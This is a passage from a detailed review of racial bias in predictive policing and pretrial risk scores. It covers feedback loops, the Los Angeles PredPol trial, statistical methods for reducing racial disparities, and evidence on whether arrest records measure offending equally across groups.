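If the racial gap in arrests comes from unequal enforcement, arrest is a biased label, and Mayson would look for a less biased outcome to predict. If no data fairly represent the crime that matters, she thinks officials shouldn't use a prediction to justify coercion. If offending rates differ by race, which she would attribute to segregation and unequal access to resources, she would keep the forecast but use it to offer people support instead of restraining them.

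Her argument therefore does not fit well with criticism that focuses on biased policing, because it would apply even if the police treated everyone equally. She also rejects remedies that many of these critics prefer, such as removing inputs that correlate with race or abandoning algorithms.

Mayson accepts that officials can sometimes correct distorted data. Ensign and colleagues' urn correction is an example, but it works because they specified how patrols discover crime. For most real datasets, nobody knows the true rate of offending, so an analyst can't tell how large the correction should be.

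### Crimes that victims report

Defenders of predictive policing reply that the critics have studied the wrong records. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, point out that most place-based systems learn from crimes the public reports, such as burglary, robbery and assault. A car theft victim can report the crime whether or not a patrol was nearby, so these records depend less on where the police went.

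The urn model partly supports this reply. Let w be the weight on crimes that patrols discover and 1 − w the weight on crimes that residents report. If both kinds of record reflect the true crime rates λ_A and λ_B, then A's long-run share of the patrols, x, satisfies this equation:

x = [w·x·λ_A + (1 − w)·λ_A] / [w·x·λ_A + w·(1 − x)·λ_B + (1 − w)·(λ_A + λ_B)]

The numerator is the rate of new records from district A, and the denominator is the rate from both districts. In Oakland's two districts with the most recorded drug incidents, estimated daily drug use was 3.69 and 2.82, so the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. If the software uses only discovered crimes, the first district ends up with 100%. If it gives equal weight to reported crimes, that district gets about 60%, so accurate reports would remove most of the error. But in Ensign and colleagues' simulations, PredPol's own algorithm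 still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported crimes.

Reports aren't a neutral measure of crime either. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that groups with a lower opinion of the police are less likely to report crimes they witness, which would make crime look rarer in neighbourhoods that distrust the police. Other evidence suggests that reports can also make crime look more common. In New York, quality-of-life complaints rose more in the lower-income communities of colour with the largest influxes of white residents, and those complaints were more likely to end in a summons or arrest. Richardson and colleagues also note that the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treated racial bias in calls for service as an open question in 2018.

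Uneven reporting doesn't create a feedback loop by itself. If one district always reports half its burglaries and another reports a third, the forecast will be wrong by a roughly constant amount. A loop would also require patrols to change how much people report, or how officers record the calls. Critics are right that data on reported crimes can be biased, but a system that relies mostly on those data is less likely to produce the runaway growth seen in the simulations.

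### The Los Angeles field trial

Brantingham and colleagues also tested whether predictive policing changed the racial make-up of arrests, using a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. The Markup notes that PredPol's founders ran this research themselves.

Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to patrol in their spare time. At random, either an algorithm or a human crime analyst chose the boxes, and officers didn't know which. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. The table gives arrests of Black, Latino and white people, with the North Hollywood figures adjusted for an unequal number of days:

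| Division | Who chose the boxes | Arrests in the division | Black | Latino | Arrests inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 1,016 | 11.5% | 68.9% | 33 |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 1,092 | 10.8% | 69.2% | 61 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 1,614 | 14.9% | 57.4% | 34 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 1,531 | 14.9% | 57.5% | 57 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 2,840 | 66.4% | 29.7% | 102 |
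| Southwest | Algorithm | 2,702 | 67.3% | 30.0% | 208 |

The racial shares of arrests across the divisions barely changed (p = 0.70). Inside the boxes, police made nearly twice as many arrests on days assigned to the algorithm, which the researchers attribute to its success in finding places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill and didn't change significantly in the other two divisions.

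The evidence from arrests inside the boxes is weaker. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. Across all three divisions, the difference in racial shares was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), but only 169 of these arrests were on the analysts' days, so the test could have missed a moderate change.

In the trial, using the algorithm instead of a human analyst didn't noticeably change who got arrested. This result can't show that either method was fair, because analysts also work from police data. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

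The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. The police switched between the two methods from day to day in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up over months would have affected the days under both methods. To detect such distortion, the police would need to assign whole districts to one method for long periods and keep their records separate.

### Place-based prediction in 2026

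The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, but place-based prediction still has supporters. In a July 2026 review for the R Street Institute, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, Jillian Snider describes place-based prediction as an extension of hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on the few places where crime clusters. She considers the evidence for hot spots policing strong but the results of place-based prediction mixed. She supports predictive policing if agencies check that their tools work and add safeguards.

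Researchers still rely on simulations to study the racial effects of predictive policing, and these require assumptions about unreported crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models Baltimore and applies the same reporting rate to every neighbourhood. Its limitations section notes that different rates would affect the results, and that a few days of high crime in neighbourhoods with a different racial majority could reverse a system's bias.

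Some newer systems select people using data that doesn't come from the police. In September 2026, Techdirt discussed a 404 Media investigation into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. A model like this could help create biased arrest records without starting from any, if the stops lead to searches and arrests.

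## The view that race can be designed out of a model

Some researchers agree that policing can affect risk scores through criminal records, but still want officials to have the scores. They think a developer can build a model so that race has no influence on its predictions. Kristian Lum, who co-wrote the Oakland simulation, helped develop one method for doing this.

Saying that race has "no influence" on a model can mean two things. On a narrow reading, the model may use criminal history but must not give it extra weight as a proxy for race. On a broad reading, scores must have the same distribution in every racial group, which researchers call statistical parity. A score can meet the narrow condition and still be higher on average for Black defendants, because their records are longer on average.

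### Why deleting the race column fails

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, explain the problem with an invented example of 50 Black and 50 white defendants. Forty of the Black defendants and 15 of the white defendants have a prior record. A linear model predicts who will miss a court date, using both record and race:

risk = 0.038 + 0.541 × record + 0.330 × Black

If the developer deletes race and fits the model again, the weight on the record rises:

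risk = 0.111 + 0.707 × record

The increase follows from a standard formula for omitted variables:

weight without race = weight with race + (effect of race × α)

Here α is the share of people with a record who are Black (40 of 55) minus the share of people without one who are Black (10 of 45), or about 0.505. The new weight is therefore 0.541 + 0.330 × 0.505, or about 0.71. Deleting race shrinks the gap between the groups' average scores from 60 percentage points to 35, but part of the remaining gap is the effect of race, which now reaches the score through the record.

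A developer could also delete every input that varies with race, but that might leave the model with no inputs. Yang and Dobbie examined 264,379 cases in which New York City courts released Black or white men before trial between 2008 and 2013. Every input they tested varied with race, including age, current charge, prior convictions and missed court dates.

The extra weight was much smaller in these real data than in the invented example. Leaving race out changed the estimated effect of being ten years older from −2.6 to −2.8 percentage points, and the effect of a drink-driving charge from −6.4 to −7.2. By a rough calculation from the published averages and weights, the racial gap in average scores is about 2.4 points without race in the model and about 2.1 points once the extra weight is removed. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences in the inputs, which is why several methods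 change the inputs or limit how the model can use them.

### Ranking people within their racial group

In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum replace each input with a version that is statistically independent of race. For a single input x and a racial group z, the new value is:

x̃ = F⁻¹(F_z(x))

F_z(x) is the person's rank within their own racial group, as a share between 0 and 1. F⁻¹ converts that rank to the value with the same rank among all defendants. Suppose 70% of Black defendants have five or fewer prior arrests, 70% of white defendants have three or fewer, and 70% of all defendants have four or fewer. The method would change both a Black defendant's five arrests and a white defendant's three arrests to four. Many people share the same number of arrests, so the method breaks ties at random.

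Adjusting each input separately isn't enough, because combinations of inputs can still reveal race. A long record at a young age might be more common in one group even after both age and record have the same distribution in every group. Johndrow and Lum therefore adjust the inputs in sequence, ranking each person among people of the same race who have similar values on the inputs already adjusted:

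x̃ⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹(Fⱼ(xⱼ given race and x̃₁, …, x̃ⱼ₋₁))

They tested this on the Broward County file with six inputs: age, sex, adult priors and three counts of juvenile offences. Random forests trained on the adjusted inputs gave nearly the same distribution of scores for every racial group, and the AUC for rearrest fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. These are the results when they predicted rearrest for anyone with a score above 50%:

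| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, original inputs | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| False positive rate, adjusted inputs | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Rearrested among those predicted to be, original inputs | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Rearrested among those predicted to be, adjusted inputs | 75% | 63% | 65% |

The method equalises scores across racial groups, but the same score can still correspond to different rearrest rates. Among people predicted to be rearrested, the gap between Black and white defendants' actual rearrest rates grew from 4 to 12 percentage points. False positive rates became more similar, although white defendants now had the highest.

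Johndrow and Lum accept the larger gap because they don't trust rearrest as a measure of reoffending. They argue that modelers should assume reoffending doesn't differ by race unless there is good evidence that it does. If the groups do reoffend at different rates, the method also removes real differences in risk.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) avoid that assumption in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* by removing only the differences in inputs between people of different races who would have the same outcome. Courts don't observe that outcome for everyone, so the researchers estimated the differences from the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City. They report that this eliminated algorithmic discrimination, as they define it, and made the predictions more accurate.

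### Training against an adversary

A developer can also leave the inputs alone and constrain the score. Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, trained two neural networks together. One predicts rearrest from a person's record. The other, called the adversary, receives only the first network's prediction and uses it to predict the person's race. The first network's training minimises this quantity:

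L = L_y − α × L_d

L_y is the error in predicting rearrest and L_d is the adversary's error in predicting race. Because of the minus sign, training favours predictions from which the adversary can't recover race. α, which they set to 1, controls how much this counts relative to accuracy.

They trained the networks on 8,230 Black and white people from Broward County and tested them on another 2,213. The gaps in the table are differences between Black and white people, in percentage points:

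| Score | AUC | Gap in share rated high risk | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.66 | 18 | 17 | 22 |
| Network without adversary | 0.72 | 21 | 15 | 27 |
| Network with adversary | 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The adversary nearly eliminated all three gaps and lowered AUC by 0.02. Calibration was somewhat worse than for COMPAS, especially near the 50% cut-off, so the same score still corresponded to different rearrest rates by race. Wadsworth and colleagues chose this model after trying various settings and reported no margins of error, so its near-zero gaps may be partly due to chance.

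Only the adversary requires race data, and only during training, so the finished network can score people without a race input. The network has to use the other inputs differently to bring the groups' scores closer together. The network trained without an adversary relied mostly on age, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, while the one trained with it used a wider range of inputs. The adversary also received only the final prediction, so the network's inner layers may still contain information about race.

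### Mapping Black defendants' records onto white defendants' records

Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, propose treating Black defendants as if they were white. They used 300,000 cases from one large US metropolitan area. In each case, a magistrate had released the defendant at arraignment, the first hearing after an arrest. The model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months. They had already dropped data that people involved in the system might object to, such as race, postcode, employment, juvenile records and arrests for minor offences, leaving 21 inputs.

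The researchers first trained the model on white defendants only, because they reasoned that heavy policing was unlikely to have inflated these defendants' records. This did not remove the disparity. The model predicted a violent arrest for 28% of white defendants and 41% of Black defendants, while the actual rates were 7.5% and 11%. (Both predicted rates are far too high because the researchers treated a missed violent arrest as eight times as bad as a false alarm.) Since the model was trained without data on Black defendants, the gap had to come from their inputs.

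The next step changes those inputs by optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. If X is a Black defendant's set of inputs, the method looks for the map T that minimises

E‖X − T(X)‖²

subject to the condition that T(X) has the same distribution as white defendants' inputs. In practice, a computer matches a sample of m Black defendants to n white defendants by choosing weights Γᵢⱼ that minimise

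Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Yⱼ‖²

where Yⱼ is a white defendant's set of inputs. The weights for each Black defendant must add up to 1/m, and those for each white defendant to 1/n. Each Black defendant then receives a weighted average of the matched white defendants' inputs. In Berk and colleagues' illustration, the method turns an 18-year-old with three robbery arrests, the first arrest at 14, into a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16.

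The calculation needs so much memory that they ran it on only 4,000 Black defendants. For anyone new, they used random forests to approximate the map. They also let the model give both answers when it couldn't separate them at a 95% confidence level:

| Forecast | White | Black, exact map | Black, approximate map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Violent arrest | 3% | 3% | 3% |
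| Could be either | 39% | 39% | 43% |

The exact map equalises the forecasts, and the approximate one, which a court would have to use, nearly does. White defendants' scores don't change, so the model is as accurate for them as before. Berk and colleagues don't measure how well the new forecasts match Black defendants' recorded arrests, because they think those arrests also reflect how police treat people after release. They report similar error rates for the two groups, but only after transporting the outcomes as well as the inputs, which lowered the Black arrest rate from 11% to 7.5%. The actual arrest rates remain unequal, so a forecast of no violent arrest would probably be wrong more often for Black defendants.

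### Searching among equally accurate models

A developer who trains many models on the same data often finds several that are about equally accurate but give some people different predictions. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. It means a developer may be able to choose a model with smaller disparities at little cost. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem:

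minimise |disparity(f)|, subject to loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(current model)

The disparity could be the difference between two groups' average scores, and δ is the performance loss the developer will tolerate. They found that COMPAS had larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any of the models that performed about as well. They suggest that auditors could search for such models to test a developer's claim that a disparity is necessary.

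Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, applied a similar search to data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They measured disparities by nationality, age and sex, but not by race. Nationality is a poor substitute for race because Spain has both non-white citizens and white foreign residents.

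Singh and Castillo's data cover 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. The label is a return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release, so it doesn't count people who return for an older crime. They turned the legal rules into an algorithm and revised it until it matched the labels that government researchers assigned by hand. The label requires more than an arrest, but it can still reflect choices by police and prosecutors.

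They trained simple points-based models and then searched for ones that minimised the largest gap in error rates between any two groups, while staying within one percentage point of the original model's error. The search produced 78 models. To avoid choosing one arbitrarily, they gave each person the lowest score any of the 78 assigned. The table shows results for 1,881 people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy for people who returned to prison and its accuracy for those who did not. The gaps are in percentage points.

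| Model | Balanced accuracy | Largest gap in false positive rate | Largest gap in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 55.3% | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| New model, no search | 70.0% | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Search plus lowest score | 70.6% | 0.5 | 5.9 |

Most of the improvement over RisCanvi came from retraining, not from the search. In the training data, the search and the lowest-score rule together reduced the largest gap in false positive rates from 30.1 to 14.2 points, while balanced accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.6%. But among the people released in 2019, the new model already had small gaps before the search, and these varied by two or three points between runs. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that the search reduces disparities for people the model has not seen. Other differences remain, since equal error rates do not require equal average scores or calibration.

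Another problem with multiplicity is that a person's prediction may depend on which model the developer happened to choose. Singh and Castillo derived a lower limit on how often models of a given accuracy agree. By their formula, if 78 models each misclassified 30% of people, two picked at random might agree as little as 57% of the time. Their own models agreed 91% of the time, but about 30% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one model.

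The lowest-score rule resolves these disagreements in the prisoner's favour, which Singh and Castillo compare to giving defendants the benefit of the doubt. The new model's false positive rate fell from 43% before the search to 28%, but the share of returning prisoners it missed rose from 17% to 31%.

### The same record, a different score

Ranking people within racial groups, or mapping one group's records onto another's, can give two people with identical records different scores. In the earlier ranking example, the method changed a Black man's five arrests to four. A white man with five arrests has an unusually long record for his group, so the method might change his to seven. A judge who followed the scores could detain the white man and release the Black man despite their identical records, which critics consider racial discrimination.

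One reply is that people with identical records may have behaved differently if police arrest one group more readily than the other. This is a good reason to adjust the records, but it doesn't show how large the adjustment should be. Both methods remove the whole difference between groups, which is right only if none of it comes from differences in conduct.

Berk and colleagues reply that their method makes Black defendants as a group better off and leaves white defendants no worse off, because white defendants' scores stay the same. They call this a Pareto improvement, but the comparison covers only defendants. If the new scores understate some defendants' risk, their victims are worse off, and Berk and colleagues note that most victims of the recent rise in shootings in American cities were Black.

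Yang and Dobbie avoid the objection by using race to fit the model but not to score people. Once the model has estimated the separate effects of race and record, they replace each person's race with the population average. In their invented example, half the defendants are Black, so everyone's score becomes:

risk = 0.038 + 0.541 × record + 0.330 × 0.5

Two people with the same record now get the same score, and the record no longer carries extra weight as a proxy for race. But the gap between the groups' average scores falls only from 35 points to 27, because more of the Black defendants have a record. The other proposal is to fit the model on white defendants and apply it to everyone without changing any inputs. Berk and colleagues did this as their first step, and their model still predicted violence for 41% of Black defendants and 28% of white defendants.

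Yang and Dobbie argue that both their proposals satisfy the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and report that both would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained in New York. Berk and colleagues say only that their method might survive a court challenge. Both articles appeared before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, so their legal analysis may be out of date.

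## Does an arrest measure the same thing for every group?

Whether developers should adjust criminal records by race, and by how much, depends largely on whether police are equally likely to arrest offenders of every race. Defenders and critics of risk scores disagree mainly about this. For any group and any type of crime:

arrests = offences × chance of arrest per offence

Police files give the number of arrests, but to estimate the chance that an offence leads to arrest, researchers also need a count of offences that doesn't depend on arrests. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) describes the usual approach, which divides a racial gap in arrests or imprisonment into a part due to differences in crime and a remainder. Researchers often interpret the remainder as discrimination, but it includes any error in the measure of crime.

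### How to count offences that police don't see

Researchers have five main kinds of evidence, and each misses something:

| Evidence | How it measures offending | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Interviewers ask a sample of households about crimes they suffered and who committed them | Murder and crimes without a victim, such as drug use; victims can also misjudge an offender's race |
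| Police incident data | Officers record the crimes they know about, including those that end without an arrest | Crimes nobody reports, and reports the police dismiss |
| Self-reports | People answer questions about their own offences and arrests | Offences people hide or forget, and people in prison or without a home |
| Direct observation | Researchers watch streets or encounters between police and the public | Offences in private, and most places and times |
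| Sensor data | Phones or cameras record conduct such as driving speed | Offences that sensors can't detect, and people or roads they don't cover |

Arrest records can omit a large share of offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites survey estimates that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. Different offences also call for different evidence, so the answer for robbery may not apply to drug possession.

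### Violence

Most victims of violence see the offender. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, compared their descriptions with arrest figures. The survey file he used covers 151,055 households. The table gives each group's share of people involved in violent crime other than murder:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 60% | 13% | 18% |
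| Offenders, as victims described them | 52% | 29% | 14% |
| Offenders in crimes reported to police | 48% | 35% | 13% |
| People arrested | 46% | 33% | 18% |

Black people's share of arrests was more than twice their share of the population, but close to their share of offenders. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault, Beck found no statistically significant difference between the share of offenders and the share of arrests for either Black or white people.

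Dividing a group's share of arrests by its share of offenders gives a rough idea of its relative chance of arrest. For crimes reported to the police, this ratio is 0.95 for both Black and white people. For all crimes, including unreported ones, it is 1.14 for Black people and 0.88 for white people, which would make a Black offender about 1.3 times as likely to be arrested as a white offender. The two comparisons differ because people reported a larger share of the crimes that Black offenders committed.

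The figure of 1.3 is uncertain. Black people accounted for 29% of offenders and 33% of arrests, a difference within the survey's margin of error. In 9% of incidents with one offender, victims also couldn't tell whether the offender was Hispanic. If they described some Hispanic offenders only as white, the calculation understates white offenders' chance of arrest.

National totals can also hide differences between places. Fogliato and colleagues looked for these in police incident data on about 3.5 million violent crimes in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. These are the shares of incidents that led to an arrest:

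| Offence | Incidents | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Police arrested a larger share of white offenders than of Black offenders for every offence. Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate lowers the state's arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

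Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates in such places. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help find a suspect. Most violence is between people of the same race, so either would lower the arrest rate for Black offenders. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute. The incident data can't separate these explanations.

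Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for the state, weapon, injuries, victim's race and other details. White offenders still had about 27% higher odds of arrest than Black offenders for robbery and 3% to 4% higher odds for assault. But the estimates depended on which incidents were included. White offenders tended to have higher odds of arrest if the victim was white, but the gap shrank or reversed if the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that their model was misspecified and that a single number can't summarize the effect of race. They also cite Lantz and Wenger, who found that Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested overall, but slightly more likely when both had taken part in the same crime.

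The incident study also covers only incidents with a single offender, which leaves out many of the crimes in which Black offenders took part. In Beck's survey data, Black people made up 22% of offenders in single-offender incidents and 43% in incidents with several offenders.

These results partly support Skeem and Lowenkamp's decision to give most weight to violent arrests when they tested the federal probation tool. For violent crimes known to police, there is little sign nationally that Black offenders are more likely to be arrested. Even The Sentencing Project, an advocacy group, accepts in its 2023 report on racial disparities, *One in Five*, that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, property crimes.

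Arrests for violent crimes are still an uneven measure of violence. A model trained on arrests throughout Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk posed by people in Memphis, where most recorded offenders are Black. It would also underestimate how often people who commit rape reoffend, because only about a quarter of the rapes in the incident data led to an arrest.

### Drugs

The evidence on drugs points more clearly to unequal enforcement. The Sentencing Project reports that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at roughly similar rates, but Black people make up about a quarter of drug arrests and 14% of the population. If use were equal across the whole population, a Black user would be about twice as likely to be arrested as anyone else:

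(0.25 / 0.14) / (0.75 / 0.86) ≈ 2

That calculation treats all drug users alike. People who use drugs daily, buy them outdoors or also sell them are more likely to be arrested, and racial groups may differ in how often they do these things. Mitchell and Caudy, in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests*, tested some common explanations and found that differences in drug and other offending could not account for the disparity.

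Self-reports allow a closer comparison, because the same person can report both the offence and the arrest. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) uses the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which the Oakland simulation also used. Among men who admitted to drug offences or to driving under the influence, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested for them. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because people may lie about both the offence and the arrest, and the sample leaves out prisoners, many of whom have drug arrests.

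Police searches can create such a gap. The Sentencing Project reports that police search 6.2% of the Black drivers they stop, 9.2% of Latino drivers and 3.6% of white drivers, but are often less likely to find drugs or weapons on the Black and Latino drivers. If two groups carry drugs equally often, the group that police search more will have more possession arrests.

### Speeding

Speeding is easier to study because phones can measure it directly. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) used second-by-second driving speeds from hundreds of thousands of people in ten large US cities. The time people spent speeding was almost uncorrelated with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Police concentrated speeding enforcement in mostly non-white neighbourhoods in some cities and in mostly white ones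 in others. On average, after adjusting for actual speeding, enforcement was moderately more concentrated in non-white neighbourhoods.

This comparison is between neighbourhoods, so it can't show whether officers treat two drivers on the same road differently. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) comes closer, using 19.3 million location readings from 222,838 rideshare drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial or ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to be cited for speeding than white drivers travelling at the same speed. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, the analysis includes only about 1,400 citations, and the drivers worked for Lyft, which gave them a reason to avoid violations. The results may differ for other drivers.

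With traffic cameras, no officer chooses which driver to ticket. Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, found that camera tickets in Chicago matched the racial mix of people on the road better than police stops did. Black drivers were still more likely to get a camera ticket, which could come from differences in speed, road design or where the city chose to put the cameras.

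A speeding ticket doesn't usually count as a prior arrest, so this evidence is only indirectly relevant to risk scores. But officers who stop a driver for speeding may search the car, and what they find can lead to an arrest.

### Arrests and crime in the same places

Both sides of the debate can cite the geography of arrests in their support. Neil and MacDonald (2022), in *Where Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Policing Come From*, mapped arrests and reported crimes in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Washington, Tucson and Colorado Springs from 2014 to 2019. They used census block groups, which are smaller than most neighbourhoods. About 5% of block groups typically accounted for around 40% of a city's arrests, and these block groups stayed largely the same from year to year.

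Black people had the highest arrest rate in all six cities, and much of the racial gap came from a small number of places. In Los Angeles, there were 0.481 arrests per Black resident over the six years and 0.086 per white or other non-Hispanic resident. The 5% of block groups with the most arrests accounted for nearly half of that gap, and the top quarter for 87%.

Many of these places also had the most reported crime. Neil and MacDonald estimated how much the gap would shrink without the arrests in the 5% of block groups with the most crime. In New York it would fall by 42.5%, from 0.40 to 0.23 arrests per person, and in Washington and Tucson it would fall by about 20%. The link between crime and arrests hardly changed when they adjusted for poverty, population and racial composition.

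The study doesn't show whether the people arrested had committed the crimes that brought police to the area, although defenders of risk scores can read it as evidence that police make arrests where crime is. If a department sends more officers to a block because of shootings, those officers may also catch more drug users, while people who use the same drugs on a quieter street avoid arrest. Violence could then raise drug arrests among neighbours who had no part in it. Neil and MacDonald leave this question open, but suggest comparing types of crime and types of arrest within each place, since many possession arrests in a violent area could mean that officers were using possession as a pretext.

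### How much unequal arrest rates affect risk scores

*Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) reviews the research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. Neil and Zanger-Tishler note that most tests for algorithmic bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. They describe several ways in which biased arrest records could bias a risk score, but found little research that estimates the size of the effect.

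Zilka and colleagues tried to make such an estimate by adding simulated offences to real arrest records from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They calculated four published risk scores, none of which uses race as an input, for a random sample of 10,000 people. Two of the scores come from the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool, and one from Virginia's pretrial tool. The fourth is OGRS3, a British scale that predicts reconviction.

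They first compared Black and white people of the same sex, similar age and similar numbers of arrests for each type of crime. The scores were only slightly higher for Black people. But two people with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of crimes, so the researchers also estimated offences for every combination of age, sex and race:

offences = arrests / arrest rate

The arrest rates came from self-reports for drug offences and driving under the influence, and from victim surveys for violence and property crime. Suppose police made 100 drug arrests in each of two groups, and 2% of drug offences led to an arrest in the first group and 4% in the second. The first group would have committed 5,000 offences and the second 2,500.

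People without an arrest record commit some of these crimes. The number of unseen offences that the researchers assigned to people in the file was therefore:

unseen offences = λ × offences − arrests

Here λ is the share of all offences that people with an arrest record committed. The researchers distributed the unseen offences at random within each group, but gave people with more arrests for a crime a higher chance of receiving more of the same crime:

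chance of receiving an offence ∝ average unseen offences per person + ω × the person's own arrests

The parameter ω controls how closely a person's unseen offences follow their arrests. No public data show what it should be. Finally, the researchers matched people again, this time on their estimated total offences. The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores exceeded white people's, as a percentage of each score's range:

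| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| OGRS3 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The gap grows because the tools count only arrests, and Black and white people with the same estimated offending tend to have different numbers of arrests. On the Public Safety Assessment's six-point scale for any arrest, a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point. The gap for violent arrests is smaller, probably because that score depends less on drug and drink-driving arrests. Zilka and colleagues recommend giving less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest may vary most between groups.

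The size of these gaps depends on strong assumptions. The table uses λ = 1, meaning that only people with an arrest record committed crimes. The gaps shrank slightly when Zilka and colleagues estimated λ from data, and persisted when they varied ω and other settings. The arrest rates are national averages that may not fit Houston. Zilka and colleagues tried larger racial differences in arrest rates but not smaller ones, because they wanted to illustrate the potential harm. The incident data from 16 states suggest that smaller or even reversed differences are realistic for violence in some places. The results for Hispanic people changed so much with the settings that Zilka and colleagues consider them unreliable.

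The study therefore gives a plausible range for the bias that unequal arrest rates could cause, but does not measure that bias. It is most convincing for scores that count many drug and drink-driving arrests, because the self-reports provide separate evidence that arrest rates for those offences differ by race.

### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Even if police arrested every offender, records of past cases would still give a distorted picture of risk. Someone in jail can't be arrested for a new crime in the community, so the records don't show what that person would have done if released.

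Suppose every defendant in two groups of 100 has a 40% chance of rearrest if released. Judges detain 20 people in the first group and 60 in the second. Of those released, 32 of 80 in the first group and 16 of 40 in the second are rearrested. If a developer counts everyone in jail as "not rearrested", the rates are 32% and 16%, and the second group looks half as risky as the first. Heavier detention can therefore make a group look safer, while heavier policing makes it look more dangerous. A dataset with both problems might look reasonable because the errors partly cancel out.

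The usual solution is to train the model only on people who were released. Let Y be the recorded outcome, Y(0) the outcome if the person is released, X the person's recorded features, and T = 0 a decision to release. The developer wants to know the average of Y(0) for people with features X, and estimates it this way:

E[Y(0) given X] = E[Y given X and T = 0]

This works if courts released at least some people with each set of features, and if released and detained people with the same features were equally risky. The second condition is doubtful because judges often know things that aren't in the file. If they detain the defendants who make threats in court, the people they release will be safer than others with the same record. If they are also stricter with one racial group, the size of the error will differ by race. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used near-random judge assignments in New York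 to get around this problem.

Developers who ask a language model to write the code may not get even the basic correction. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on prediction tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment, so the results don't show how often models would make the mistake with criminal records. But child welfare is a close parallel. Staff investigate some reports about children and screen out others, and they need to know how likely a child is to be referred again if they do nothing. For families they did investigate, the recorded outcome may reflect the help the family received.

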